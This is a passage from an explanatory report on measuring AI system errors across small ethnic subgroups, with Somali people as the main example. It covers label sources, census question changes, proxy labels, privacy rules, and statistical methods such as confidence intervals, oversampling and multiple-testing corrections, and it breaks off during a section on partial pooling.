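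### Labels for training and labels for evaluation

Developers sometimes give a model group labels during training so that it treats the groups more equally. Wang and colleagues tested whether developers should use the same fine labels that the evaluator will use later. They used US census data from California and compared an ordinary neural network with five algorithms designed to make predictions fairer.

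The models predicted people's incomes, or whether their commute took more than 20 minutes. The researchers trained each model with three sets of group labels. One put all Asian people and Pacific Islanders together, another separated Asians from Pacific Islanders, and the most detailed used more than ten groups, such as Hmong, Cambodian and Asian Indian. The researchers included only subgroups with at least 300 people.

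The researchers evaluated each model on the most detailed set of labels, whichever set it had trained on. Among people for whom the correct answer was yes, they averaged the model's predicted probability of yes within each subgroup, then measured the largest difference between any two subgroups. This resembles the largest gap in false negative rates, but without a threshold.

The finest training labels did not always give the smallest gap. For journey times, an algorithm trained with just two groups, Asian and Pacific Islander, had the smallest gap, at 3 percentage points. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model may learn chance patterns in the data when a group is small, and that some subgroups are similar enough for data from one to improve predictions for another. Methods that adjust a finished model, for example by setting a separate threshold for each group, may be an exception. They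 estimate only one or two numbers per group, so they are less likely to fail with fine labels.

How much a subgroup needs its own training data also depends on the task. In another experiment, the researchers trained separate models on equal numbers of Black women, White women, Black men and White men, then tested each model on Black women. The four models predicted income about equally well. For journey times, the model trained on Black women had an AUC of 0.67, while the model trained on White men had an AUC of 0.59. A speech company could run a similar test to find out how well a recogniser trained on Nigerian speakers works for Somali speakers.

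These results give no reason to evaluate on coarse labels, since Wang and colleagues needed the ten or more subgroups in the test data to discover that two training groups worked best. For small groups, they suggest adding error bars and showing results for the larger group alongside. A developer who tries several sets of training labels should compare them on one set of cases and measure the chosen model on another, because that model may have scored best partly by chance.

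The same distinction applies to people who fit none of the listed groups. Wang and colleagues tried treating people who had chosen "Other" as a separate group, moving each to the group of the most similar person, and leaving them out of training. Treating them as a separate group often worked best for predicting employment, but not always for income. In an evaluation, however, moving people to another group would overrule what they said about themselves. Wang and colleagues give the example of software that puts a non-binary person into a gendered group.

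### Letting an algorithm search for groups

All these methods require someone to suspect that the system does badly on a particular group before testing for it. In subgroup discovery, an algorithm instead sorts the test cases into clusters, and the evaluator then looks for clusters on which the system does badly.

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* applied this to the system that detects an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. A separate image model, trained on ordinary pictures, converted each X-ray into a list of numbers. The researchers combined these numbers with the system's predictions and used a clustering algorithm to form 15 groups of similar cases. They assigned 22,281 new images to these groups and measured the system's errors in each group.

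Accuracy ran from 61% to 92% across the discovered groups, compared with 80% to 94% across groups based on recorded facts such as age, sex, race and the direction of the X-ray. But base rates alone could have produced much of that wider range. The condition was present in 61% of the images in one group and only 8% in another. Overall, the system found 47% of true cases and correctly cleared 94% of the other images. With those same rates in both groups, its accuracy would have been

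0.61 × 47% + 0.39 × 94% = 65%

in one and

0.08 × 47% + 0.92 × 94% = 90%

in the other.

The false negative rate, which ranged from 2% to 90%, is more informative because it doesn't depend directly on the base rate. But the group with a rate of 2% is partly an artefact of the method. The algorithm used the system's predictions to form the groups, and this one consisted almost entirely of images that the system had flagged. The system's accuracy on this group, 61%, is therefore close to the share of flagged images in the whole test set that really showed the condition, which was roughly 58% based on the overall figures. A hospital would learn little from this group except that the system raises many false alarms.

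Other groups were more useful. In one group of mainly men with a high body mass index, the system missed about 90% of true cases, and the researchers suggest sending such patients' images to a specialist. Another group contained many patients with pacemakers. Retraining the system to do better on that group raised its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on sick and healthy patients) from 70% to 73% on a set of 200 images labelled for pacemakers. Pacific Islander was the only racial or ethnic label clearly associated with any of the groups, so an evaluation by ethnicity would have missed most of these differences.

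The strength of this approach is that nobody had to list men with a high body mass index or patients with pacemakers in advance. But the results can be hard to act on. In one group, the system missed 78% of true cases, and the researchers found no characteristic that set the group's images apart. They recommend that experts look for one and that specialists review such cases in the meantime. However, patients can't complain that their group was treated unfairly if nobody can describe that group.

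The groups also depend on the image model used to find them. When the researchers replaced the general image model with one trained on medical data, four of the 15 groups were associated with lung diseases, compared with none before. The lowest accuracy was 61% in both searches, even though they divided the patients differently.

A search can also find groups whose high error rates are due to chance. Imagine 200 groups with 50 true cases each, and a system whose underlying miss rate is 10% in every group. About five of the groups would show a miss rate of 20% or more by chance. The X-ray researchers guarded against this by forming the groups on one set of images, measuring errors on another, and correcting for the number of comparisons. An evaluator who searches for groups and measures errors on the same cases doesn't have this protection.

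### Do finer labels harden social categories?

Another possible objection to finer ethnic groups is that each additional label gives readers another opportunity to blame a difference on the group itself and overlook its social causes. Hanna and colleagues argue that censuses help to create the racial boundaries they record, and that fairness research often treats race as a fixed trait of individuals. Treating race this way may encourage the mistake. If an evaluation found that a heart-risk score was wrong for Somali patients, for example, readers might conclude that Somali hearts are different when the real cause was short medical records.

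People can also find a label harmful before anyone has published a result. Some of the participants who objected to a Somali box felt it would make them choose between being Somali and being African. They also distrusted the motive for singling out Somalis.

Keeping the broad category doesn't avoid the problem, because people created "Black African" too, and treating it as one population assumes more similarity than treating Somalis as one. Hanna and colleagues want researchers to keep using racial categories, because race affects people's lives whatever its origins, and describing outcomes by group can reveal inequality. They reject a proposal by Benthall and Haynes to have an algorithm derive "race-like" groups from patterns of segregation. They argue that people would still interpret the new groups as races, and that groups based on where people live might make little sense in a study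 of courts or schools. These objections are another reason to use subgroup discovery alongside named groups rather than instead of them.

Hanna and colleagues ask researchers to explain why race matters to the system, which categories they used and how they assigned people to them. Looking for the cause of each error also helps, since tracing a gap to short medical records, for example, leaves less room for biological guesswork. Sometimes there is a serious objection to a system that doesn't depend on group labels or a comparison of error rates. Hanna and colleagues cite a survey of predictive policing in 13 US jurisdictions, in nine of which the systems had used data from periods when the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices.

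Even researchers who accept the need for labels disagree about what to call people of African origin. Aspinall describes opposition to the word "black" from some academics and African organisations. But most people in the communities concerned found the word acceptable and often used it themselves. Some public health specialists also argue that the language of colour is needed to show white privilege and black disadvantage.

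*Cardiovascular disease, diabetes and established risk factors*, a review of research on people of sub-Saharan African descent in Europe, found that the terms also differed between countries. *Defining the Black population in Canadian health research* lists labels that range from "West Indian" to the names of single countries, and in at least one study "African" included Afro-Caribbean people. The British census has a separate box for Caribbean people, so two evaluations that both report a result for "African" patients may have tested quite different populations.

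## Collecting reliable subgroup labels

After choosing the groups, an evaluator still has to find out which test cases belong to each. The labels depend heavily on how people were asked about their group and on who had no usable answer.

### How a new form changed the Somali count

In 2011, 45,475 people in England and Wales gave Somali as their ethnic group but not as their national identity, which is a separate census question. By 2021 there were 150,090 of them, more than three times as many. In between, ONS had added the write-in space under "African", and people who typed in it online saw a list of suggestions that included Somali. The full breakdown from ONS makes the increase look very different:

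| Gave Somali as | 2011 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnic group only | 45,475 | 150,090 |
| National identity only | 42,555 | 7,360 |
| Both | 10,907 | 19,195 |
| Total | 98,937 | 176,645 |

The total rose by 78.5%, compared with 230% for the first row. In 2011, 43% of the people in the total mentioned being Somali only under national identity, but in 2021 only 4% did. Many of the additional people in the first row were therefore probably already living in the country in 2011 but had written "Somali" in a different box. Even 78.5% may overstate the real growth, because someone who ticked "African" in 2011 and gave their national identity as British was not counted as Somali then, but could easily have been in 2021.

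The same thing can happen to test data. If a hospital adds a write-in box between two evaluations, the "Somali" group in the second may include many patients who were recorded as "African" in the first. The group's error rate could then change even though the system had not. An evaluator should therefore keep the exact wording of the question with the labels.

People also write the same answer in different places. The category list on Nomis, an official website for census data, has "Somali" under the African heading, under another Black heading and under "Other ethnic group", with "Somalilander" as a separate answer. In 2021, 169,285 people gave Somali as their ethnic group, whether or not they also gave it as their national identity. Only 151,000 people wrote it in under "African", which suggests that searching only that box would miss roughly a tenth of Somali respondents.

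Leaving out the list of options would cause other problems. Aspinall cites a survey that asked people for their ethnic group without a prompt. Almost a quarter of respondents were unsure which group they belonged to or did not know what an ethnic group was, but almost all of them chose a category once they saw the census list.

### People who answer only "African"

The detailed census table has a category called "African unspecified", and the Boston hospital data had a similar group of patients who chose only "Black". Such broad answers can make a subgroup's measured error rate wrong even when every specific answer is correct.

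Suppose 500 Somali patients have retinal disease. Of these, 300 write "Somali" on the form and 200 only tick "African". The system misses 30% of the first group and 15% of the second, perhaps because the people who write "Somali" are older and more of them have cataracts. The evaluator reports a false negative rate of 30% for Somalis, but the true figure is

(300 × 30% + 200 × 15%) / 500 = 24%.

If the evaluator knew only that 40% of the Somali cases lacked a specific label and that the system missed 30% of the labelled ones, the true miss rate could be from 18%, if the system missed none of the unlabelled patients, to 58%, if it missed all of them. In general, when a share u of a subgroup's cases has no specific label and the labelled cases have an error rate of r, the subgroup's error rate lies between (1 − u)r and (1 − u)r + u.

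Asking some of the people who answered only "African" a follow-up question would narrow this range. It may be best to ask about their parents' origins, since Aspinall reports that patients considered parentage much more important to their ethnic group than birthplace, language or religion. Until then, showing "African, not specified" as a separate group is safer than guessing which subgroups its members belong to.

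### Answers that change

In a survey to check the 1991 census, officials asked some people about their ethnic group a second time. Aspinall reports that 99.6% of people in the White group gave the same answer both times, as did 98.7% in the Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi groups, but only 88.0% in the Black groups.

The differences were larger over ten years. More than 20% of UK-born Africans and Caribbeans in the 1991 census were recorded in a different group in 2001, compared with more than 10% of UK-born Indians and more than 5% of UK-born Pakistanis and Bangladeshis. Some of these changes occurred because the 2001 census offered Mixed categories for the first time. Many of these people were probably children in 1991, when their parents answered for them.

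Hospital records have the same problem. When a patient recorded as "White and Black African" returned to hospital, staff recorded the same group only 70% of the time, compared with 95% for White British patients.

People can change their answer to an ethnicity question without either answer being wrong. *How is ethnicity reported, described, and analysed in health research* (Lam, Aldridge and colleagues, 2023) describes discussions with ten young people from Nigeria, Syria, Yemen and elsewhere, who agreed that a person's ethnicity can change with experience, social pressure or a new nationality. Researchers usually treat such changes as errors and keep the most recent or most common answer. The paper also cites a study in which the association between ethnicity, school results and neurodevelopmental disorders depended on which records supplied the ethnic group. An evaluator with two conflicting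 sources can calculate the error rates with each and check whether the conclusion changes.

### What mislabelling does to a gap

In the invented broad group from earlier, the system misses 24% of the true cases in subgroup C and 6% of those in B. Suppose a fifth of the cases labelled C actually belong to B. The rate for the cases labelled C is then

0.8 × 24% + 0.2 × 6% = 20.4%.

The gap between C and the comparison group, whose rate is also 6%, appears to be 14.4 percentage points instead of 18. That is a fifth smaller, the same as the share of wrong labels.

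The missing members of C have to go somewhere, and they may raise another group's rate. Say that B has 300 true cases and C has 100, and that 20 cases from each carry the other's label. The rate for the cases labelled B becomes

(280 × 6% + 20 × 24%) / 300 = 7.2%,

and the apparent gap between B and C falls to 13.2 points. The swap moved C's rate by 3.6 points and B's by only 1.2, because 20 cases are a much larger share of C. Small subgroups therefore need the most accurate labels.

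An evaluator who knows how often the labels are wrong can reverse the calculation. If the evaluator asked a sample of people labelled C directly and found that a fifth belonged to B, the corrected miss rate for C would be (20.4% − 0.2 × 6%) / 0.8, or 24%. This works only if the mislabelled people are typical of their own subgroup. If their patient records were unusually poor, the system might miss far more than 6% of them, and the wrong labels could hide less of the gap or even exaggerate it.

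### Where labels come from

Lam and colleagues reviewed 44 of the most cited papers on population health in the UK. In 19, people had stated their own ethnic group. Another 13 used medical records, where either the patient or a member of staff may have supplied it. Seven relied on an interviewer's judgement or on criteria such as family origin, two used software that guesses ethnic group from names, and three did not give the source of their labels.

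For an AI evaluation, the main options compare as follows:

| Source | Detail it can give | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report at testing | As much as the evaluator asks for | Some people decline or give a broad answer |
| Linked records | Whatever an earlier form recorded | People whose records don't match drop out |
| Recruited panel | As much as the evaluator asks for | Volunteers may differ from the system's users |
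| Proxy label | Often only broad groups | Wrong labels may go together with the system's errors |

Self-report is usually the best choice, but someone still has to interpret the answers. *Nonrandom Missingness in Child Race and Ethnicity Records* (Krobath, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) pooled eight American health studies with 8,087 children in total. About 93% of parents had given the child's race or ethnicity, and the free-text space contained 101 different answers. The researchers assigned each written answer to an official US category without seeing which box the parent had ticked. This moved 303 children, or 4% of those with an answer, to a different category, including 117 who moved into the Black category.

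An analyst who used only the tick-boxes would have left those 117 children out of the results for Black children. But some written answers, such as "Muslim", "American" and "Massachusetts", did not fit any official category, and recoding can override what a parent meant. An evaluator should keep the original text so that others can check the recoding or group the answers differently.

The form caused much larger losses in the two studies that asked about race and Hispanic ethnicity separately. Of the 735 children identified as Hispanic, 67% had no usable answer about race, because their parents had left the question blank or chosen "other". An evaluation of Black Hispanic children based on these records would have missed an unknown number of them.

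Linking test cases to existing records avoids asking people again, but Lam and colleagues warn that matching is more likely to miss people from minority groups. Those who are matched may have the longest and most consistent records, and a score based on past diagnoses could work best for them.

Researchers also handle missing labels in ways that can hide a gap between groups. In the review by Lam and colleagues, 11 papers dropped people whose ethnicity was missing and three counted them as White. If a hospital counted Somali patients with missing labels as White, and the system made more errors for them, the recorded error rate for White patients would rise and the gap would look smaller.

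A recruited panel lets the evaluator set a target for each subgroup and ask every participant detailed questions, but the people who volunteer may not be typical of their subgroup. The National Physical Laboratory, for example, recruited actors and police cadets for its face recognition tests. A panel of Somali actors might provide precise labels but little evidence of how well a phone line works for elderly Somali callers.

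### Proxy labels from birthplace and language

When evaluators can't ask the people in the test data which group they belong to, they often infer it from other information. Birthplace and main language were already weak proxies for Somalis in 2011, and 2021 census figures show which people these proxies miss. Only 43.1% of people who identified as Somali were born in Somalia. Of those born in England, 83.8% were under 20, so a test that selected Somalis by birthplace would include few of the youngest.

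Selecting people by main language would find even fewer of those who identified as Somali, since Somali was the main language of 28.6% of them. It would also wrongly include some people, because nearly a quarter of the 61,830 people with Somali as their main language did not give Somali as their ethnic group or national identity.

A speech recogniser probably makes more errors on people whose main language is Somali than on Somalis who mainly speak English. A test that used main language to identify Somalis would then overstate the error rate for Somalis as a whole. For a retinal scan, the bias might be small, or come mainly from age, since 61.9% of people whose main language was Somali were aged 30 to 59.

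### Proxy labels from names

In the United States, a common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), estimates the probability that a person belongs to each of six broad groups. It combines how people with the same surname describe themselves with the racial makeup of the person's neighbourhood. Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, score how well BISG separates each group from everyone else, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. They report scores of 0.93 to 0.95 for the four largest groups, 0.77 for multiracial people and 0.61 for American Indians and Alaska Natives. The six groups do not separate Nigerian Americans from Somali Americans.

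An evaluator can use these probabilities as weights. If a missed patient has a 70% chance of belonging to the group, the patient counts as 0.7 of a missed case, and the false negative rate becomes

(sum of the probabilities over missed cases) / (sum of the probabilities over all true cases).

Wastvedt and colleagues show that the bias in this figure depends on how wrong the probabilities are among the cases the system missed and among those it found. To see why, take subgroup C, with 24 missed cases and 76 found ones, and suppose that the proxy undercounts C in different ways:

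| | Missed cases attributed to C | Found cases attributed to C | Estimated false negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 24 | 76 | 24% |
| Proxy undercounts both by a quarter | 18 | 57 | 24% |
| Proxy undercounts only missed cases | 18 | 76 | 19% |
| Proxy undercounts only found cases | 24 | 57 | 30% |

The proxy in the second row misses a quarter of C but still gives the right error rate. The proxies in the last two rows label more people correctly overall but give the wrong error rate, because their mistakes are correlated with the system's. An evaluator therefore can't judge a proxy only by the share of people it labels correctly.

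Measuring this relation requires true labels for at least some cases. Wastvedt and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis, in which the evaluator assumes a range of errors in the probabilities and reports the resulting range of error rates. They tested this on a model that predicts osteoporosis in women on Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, using 100,000 test cases. When they assumed that the proxy's errors were unrelated to the model's, some differences in false positive rates between groups remained even at high levels of proxy error. The ranges for all four groups overlapped when they assumed that the errors were perfectly correlated and that the proxy's average probabilities were off by 20%. They considered both assumptions extreme for this case. In small groups, the uncertainty from having few cases will probably be the bigger problem.

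Many analysts discard the probabilities and give each person the most likely label. Suppose 100 people share a surname, and 60 of them are White and 40 are Black. This practice labels all 100 as White, so 40 Black people vanish from the results. Kurbucz (2026), in *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities*, tested the effect on 464,700 registered voters in a county in North Carolina, where the voter file also records the race people reported for themselves. The table shows how far each group's turnout was below that of White voters in the same precinct, in standard deviations:

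| Group | Self-reported race | Surname probabilities | Most likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 0.551 | 0.520 | 0.454 |
| Asian | 0.525 | 0.524 | 0.428 |
| Black | 0.076 | 0.011 | 0.040 |

Using the most likely label underestimated the Hispanic and Asian gaps by about a fifth, while using the probabilities gave estimates close to the true figures. Neither method did well for Black voters, whose gap was small. Kurbucz also cites research on North Carolina voter records in which a commercial file undercounted African American voters by 28.2 percentage points, 11.9 of which were due to using single labels.

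The outcome here was turnout, not a system's errors, and the probabilities worked well partly because surnames added almost no information about turnout in Kurbucz's data once race and precinct were known. This does not hold for errors in any system that responds to names. Suppose a hospital phone line gets 60% of Somali surnames wrong and 10% of English ones. A Somali woman with an English surname would face the 10% error rate, but a surname proxy would probably count her as White, so its estimate of the error rate for Somalis would be too high.

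Guessing a person's group from a photograph carries a similar risk in tests of face recognition. A badly lit picture could cause errors in both the software that assigns the label and the system under test, so the two would tend to be wrong about the same people. A label such as "Ghanaian" would also be hard to justify from a face alone.

### Data protection and small counts

UK data protection law treats ethnic origin as special category data, which organisations may use only under extra conditions. A condition in the Data Protection Act 2018 allows its use for monitoring equality of opportunity or treatment, which suits many fairness evaluations. It doesn't cover decisions about particular individuals or uses likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress. A hospital could rely on this condition to find out whether a score works poorly for Somali patients, but would need another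 to change a particular patient's score. People can also object in writing to the use of their data for monitoring. Deliberately inferring someone's ethnicity also creates ethnicity data, so the same rules apply to proxy labels.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, separately allows providers of high-risk AI systems to use sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Providers must restrict access to the data, may not pass it to other parties, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and to organisations that use them. Anyone who isn't the provider of a high-risk system should check whether the wording in force covers them.

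Publishing the results creates another privacy problem, because a small count can reveal something about an identifiable person. For its charts of Somalis by age, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) rounded counts to the nearest 5 and left out counts below 10. In its *Ethnic group (detailed)* dataset, the ONS also swapped some unusual households with similar ones nearby and slightly altered some counts, for example by changing a four to a three or a five.

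Applying such rules to an evaluation could hide low error counts while leaving high ones visible. If a system missed 6 of 100 sick patients in one subgroup and 24 of 100 in another, a hospital following the ONS rules would publish nothing for the first and 25 for the second. Hiding a single number may not protect anyone. If the hospital publishes the broad group's total of 72 missed cases, along with 30 for A and 18 for B, readers can work out that C has 24. The hospital would also have to hide a second figure or round the total.

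Privacy concerns can also lead researchers to use broad groups. In the review by Lam and colleagues, 13 papers gave a reason for merging ethnic groups. Three cited the risk of disclosure and seven the need to avoid small subgroups. An organisation can preserve some of the detail by calculating error rates from exact labels in a secure system and applying disclosure rules only to what it publishes.

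### Official standards in late 2026

Most evaluators take their labels from forms that follow an official standard, so a change in the standard eventually changes the test data. In Britain, the ethnicity question for the 2031 censuses is still under review. Lam and colleagues note that health and administrative records do not yet reflect earlier census changes. A hospital's data may therefore lack a Somali label long after the census has made one possible.

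The United States adopted a more detailed standard when the Office of Management and Budget's *Revisions to OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024) replaced rules from 1997 that required only a few broad categories. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026), federal agencies must now collect detailed categories by default, add a Middle Eastern or North African category, and ask about race and ethnicity in one question. The standard's model form has separate boxes for Nigerian, Ethiopian and Somali people. The single question could prevent some of the missing answers that Krobath and colleagues found among Hispanic children.

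The standard is still in force, as the Office of Management and Budget (2025) confirmed, but its introduction has slowed. The Office of Management and Budget (2026) has again extended the deadline for agencies to submit their plans, this time to March 2027. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reports that the deadline for changing the forms has moved from March to September 2029. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* reports that the new question will not appear in the 2027 American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau.

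In September 2026 the bureau went further and proposed to stop asking about race and ethnicity in the 2030 census. In *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), the bureau argues that the count should be "colorblind". Contreras (2026), in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*, reports that the bureau could still ask about race in other surveys and use government records, but had not explained how it would produce detailed counts without asking people. In an outside analysis of 52,424 published comments, 86% opposed the overall proposal, though commenters aren't a representative sample. The comment period closed on 2 November.

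If the proposal takes effect, American evaluators may depend more on proxy labels, and those labels would become harder to keep accurate. The surname probabilities that Kurbucz tested came from answers to the 2010 census, and BISG also needs figures on the racial makeup of each neighbourhood.

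## Measuring error in small subgroups

Suppose a hospital has 50 Somali patients with retinal disease, all correctly labelled, and its system misses five of them. The measured false negative rate is 10%, but the same system might miss two or nine in another 50 such patients. The hospital needs to know how much the rate could vary by chance before comparing Somalis with any other group.

### How many cases a subgroup needs

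For a rate r measured from n true positives, the typical size of the chance error, called the standard error, is about

s = √(r(1 − r)/n).

About 95% of samples give a rate within 1.96 standard errors of the true one. For a measured rate of 10%, the margins are:

| True positives | Missed | 95% margin | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 8 points | 2% to 18% |
| 100 | 10 | 6 points | 4% to 16% |
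| 400 | 40 | 3 points | 7% to 13% |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases. These margins cover only sampling error, and mislabelled cases add error that a larger sample doesn't reduce.

The formula is unreliable for very small groups. If a system misses none of 20 patients, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the true miss rate were known to be 0%. But a system that misses 14% of such patients would still miss none of 20 about 5% of the time. The Wilson interval, a common alternative, gives a range of 0% to 16% for the same result. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found in simulations that the simple intervals contained the true value too rarely in small subgroups. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for this kind of analysis, switches to a different method for AUC when a group has 50 cases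 or fewer.

Real test sets often contain far fewer cases than assumed in the table. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) divided hospital patients into 30 groups by ethnicity, gender and insurance to test a model that predicts deaths. The median group had only five deaths, so the model's false negative rate for that group could only be a multiple of 20%. Across the 30 groups, the measured rate ranged from 0% to 67%, and the paper attributes the extremes partly to the small numbers.

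Comparing two groups takes more cases than measuring one. Suppose a system misses 10% of true positives in one subgroup and 5% in another. For an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, known as 80% power, each subgroup needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 432 true positives.

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. If the comparison group is so large that its 5% error rate is known almost exactly, about 200 cases in the subgroup are enough.

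Some subgroups are too small for a statistical test to detect even the largest possible difference in a given direction. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calls this a resolution limit. The paper mainly studies rates of favourable decisions. If a system refuses 90% of people overall, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them refused, for the paper's test to detect a disadvantage. The same arithmetic applies to errors. If a system misses 10% of cases overall, a subgroup with fewer than 35 actual cases can't show a significantly lower miss rate, even if the system misses none of them. A 10% miss rate would produce no misses in a group that small more than 2.5% of the time.

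Counting cases can also make the evidence look stronger than it is when many cases come from the same person. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed 4,282 recordings from 105 speakers that had been used to test speech recognisers. Errors on one person's recordings tend to be similar. When the researchers counted every recording separately, race and gender seemed to have a combined effect beyond their separate ones. When they averaged each speaker's recordings first, the margins of error became much wider and the evidence for the combined effect disappeared, although the differences by race and by gender remained. Evaluators should therefore measure sample size by the number of people rather than the number of recordings or photographs.

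### Oversampling

Somalis make up about 0.3% of the population of England and Wales, so a simple random sample would need about 144,000 people to include 432 Somalis. If one person in ten has the disease, the sample would need about 1.44 million people to include 432 Somalis with the disease.

Few organisations can run a test that large, but they can oversample, which means deliberately including more people from a small subgroup than its share of the population. Take the invented broad group with subgroups A, B and C, and suppose the evaluator can afford 1,200 true positives. A sample in proportion to the population would include 120 from C. The evaluator instead takes 400 from each:

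| Subgroup | Share of true positives in the population | Cases sampled | Missed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 400 | 20 | 1.8 |
| B | 30% | 400 | 24 | 0.9 |
| C | 10% | 400 | 96 | 0.3 |

The margin for C shrinks from 7.6 points to 4.2. But the system misses 140 of the 1,200 cases, or 11.7%, which overstates the broad group's rate because C now supplies a third of the cases. To correct this, the evaluator gives each case a weight equal to its subgroup's share of the population divided by its share of the sample:

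(1.8 × 20 + 0.9 × 24 + 0.3 × 96) / 1,200 = 7.2%.

The weighted rate has a margin of 1.5 points, compared with 1.4 for a proportional sample. The much better estimate for C justifies this small loss of precision.

Cases within the subgroup may also need weights. Suppose half of Somali patients live in neighbourhoods where recruitment is easy, and 320 of the 400 Somali cases come from there. Each of the 80 cases from elsewhere must then count four times as much as each of the 320. A sample with unequal weights is roughly as precise as one with (Σw)²/Σw² equally weighted cases, where w is each case's weight. Here that is 640²/1,600, or 256 cases.

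A false negative rate depends only on people who are sick, so a hospital with reliable diagnoses can also select diagnosed patients directly instead of testing nine healthy people for every sick one. Such a sample overrepresents sick people, so the hospital would have to reweight it to calculate the share of flagged patients who are sick.

### Gaps that appear by chance

Evaluators who compare many subgroups often report the largest gap between any two. If ten subgroups each have 100 positive cases and a system's long-run miss rate is exactly 10% in every subgroup, the standard error of each measured rate is 3 points. In a typical test, the lowest measured miss rate will be about 5.4% and the highest about 14.6%, a gap of 9 points due entirely to chance. With 100 such subgroups, the expected gap is 15 points.

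In *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022), Lum, Zhang and Bower tested six common measures of the differences between groups, including the largest gap, the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest, and the variance. In simulations that divided 5,000 people into between 5 and 150 groups, all six overstated the true differences. With equal-sized groups, the overstatement grew with the number of groups. A system could therefore look less fair by language than by age only because there are more languages than age bands. Movva and colleagues tried to rule out this effect in Boston.

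The subgroup with the worst result is also likely to improve in a second test. In the example, its expected rate falls from 14.6% to 10% without any change to the system. A developer who retrained the system between the two tests might credit the retraining. *meval* chooses which subgroups to display by combining the size of each gap with its statistical significance, so the gaps it displays will tend to be exaggerated too. As with subgroup discovery, an evaluator who picks a subgroup for its extreme result should check that result on new cases.

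Some measures reduce the noise by multiplying each subgroup's gap by its share of the population. Wang and colleagues object that this gives the least weight to underrepresented groups, which should arguably matter most. An 18-point gap for a subgroup with 0.3% of the population would count as only 0.05 points.

Subtracting the chance variation is a better correction. On average, the variance of the measured rates equals the variance of the true rates plus the average sampling variance, s². Suppose the measured rates of the ten subgroups have a standard deviation of 5 points, and so a variance of 25. Chance accounts for 3², or 9, of that variance. Subtracting it leaves an estimated variance of 16 for the true rates, so the estimated true spread is √16, or 4 points. If the subtraction gives a negative number, evaluators usually report zero.

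This estimate needs its own margin of error, and the usual way of calculating one, the bootstrap, fails badly. The evaluator repeatedly draws new samples from the test data and measures how much the result varies. But the test data already contain chance error, and each new sample adds more. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical true rates and an average of 50 people each. The ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance between groups, which was zero, even when the researchers subtracted the sampling variance once from each new sample. When they also subtracted the variance that resampling added, the intervals contained the true value at least 99% of the time.

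The researchers then applied the correction to a model that predicts which Americans earn more than $50,000. The share of high earners that the model identified had seemed to differ clearly between racial groups and between age groups, but after the correction, the evidence was also compatible with no difference. The smallest age group made up only 0.1% of the test data, so this result doesn't show that the model worked equally well for everyone.

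### Testing for differences

An evaluator can first test whether the subgroups differ at all. When they are of equal size, a suitable statistic is

(number of subgroups − 1) × (variance of the measured rates) / (sampling variance).

For the ten subgroups with a measured variance of 25, the statistic is 9 × 25 / 9 = 25. If the true rates were all equal, it would exceed 16.9 in only 5% of tests, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences.

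Herlihy and colleagues used a related test on a model that predicts which diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days, with a sample of 5,000 patients divided by race, age and gender. They found clear evidence that false positive rates differed between groups, but not that false negative rates did. The margins of error for false negative rates were so wide that they concluded the sample was too small, not that the rates were equal.

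A test for any difference among subgroups can also miss a single outlier. Suppose nine subgroups have a true miss rate of 8% and one has a rate of 20%, with 50 cases each. The test would find no significant difference roughly half the time, because the nine similar subgroups dilute the signal from the tenth. An evaluator who had a reason to suspect that subgroup before seeing the data should test it separately, whatever the overall result.

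Testing every subgroup separately creates the opposite problem, false alarms. If ten subgroups all have the same rate as the comparison group, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a subgroup counts as different only if its p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large if the true rates were equal) is below 0.005. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but detecting a rate of 10% against one of 5% with 80% power then requires about 730 true positives per subgroup instead of 432.

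The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the subgroups that the evaluator flags. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes how to apply it to fairness tests:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05 × 1/10, the next with 0.05 × 2/10, and so on.
3. Find the last p-value that is at or below its limit, and flag that subgroup and all those before it.

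Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012 and 0.018, and the rest are above 0.05. Their limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020, so the procedure flags four subgroups, while Bonferroni flags only one. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, also limit the share of false flags, because they consider wrongly flagging a subgroup less harmful than wrongly declaring that a system is fair to it. In the COMPAS data, they tested whether each of 58 subgroups defined by race, gender and age had a false positive rate more than 5 points above average, and allowed up to 10% of the flags to be false.

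### Partial pooling

So far, each subgroup's rate has come only from its own cases. Partial pooling combines them with data from related subgroups, on the assumption that an extreme rate from a few cases is probably exaggerated. Suppose a system misses 10 of 50 cases in one subgroup, or 20%, and 8% in the broad group as a whole. The calculation has four steps:

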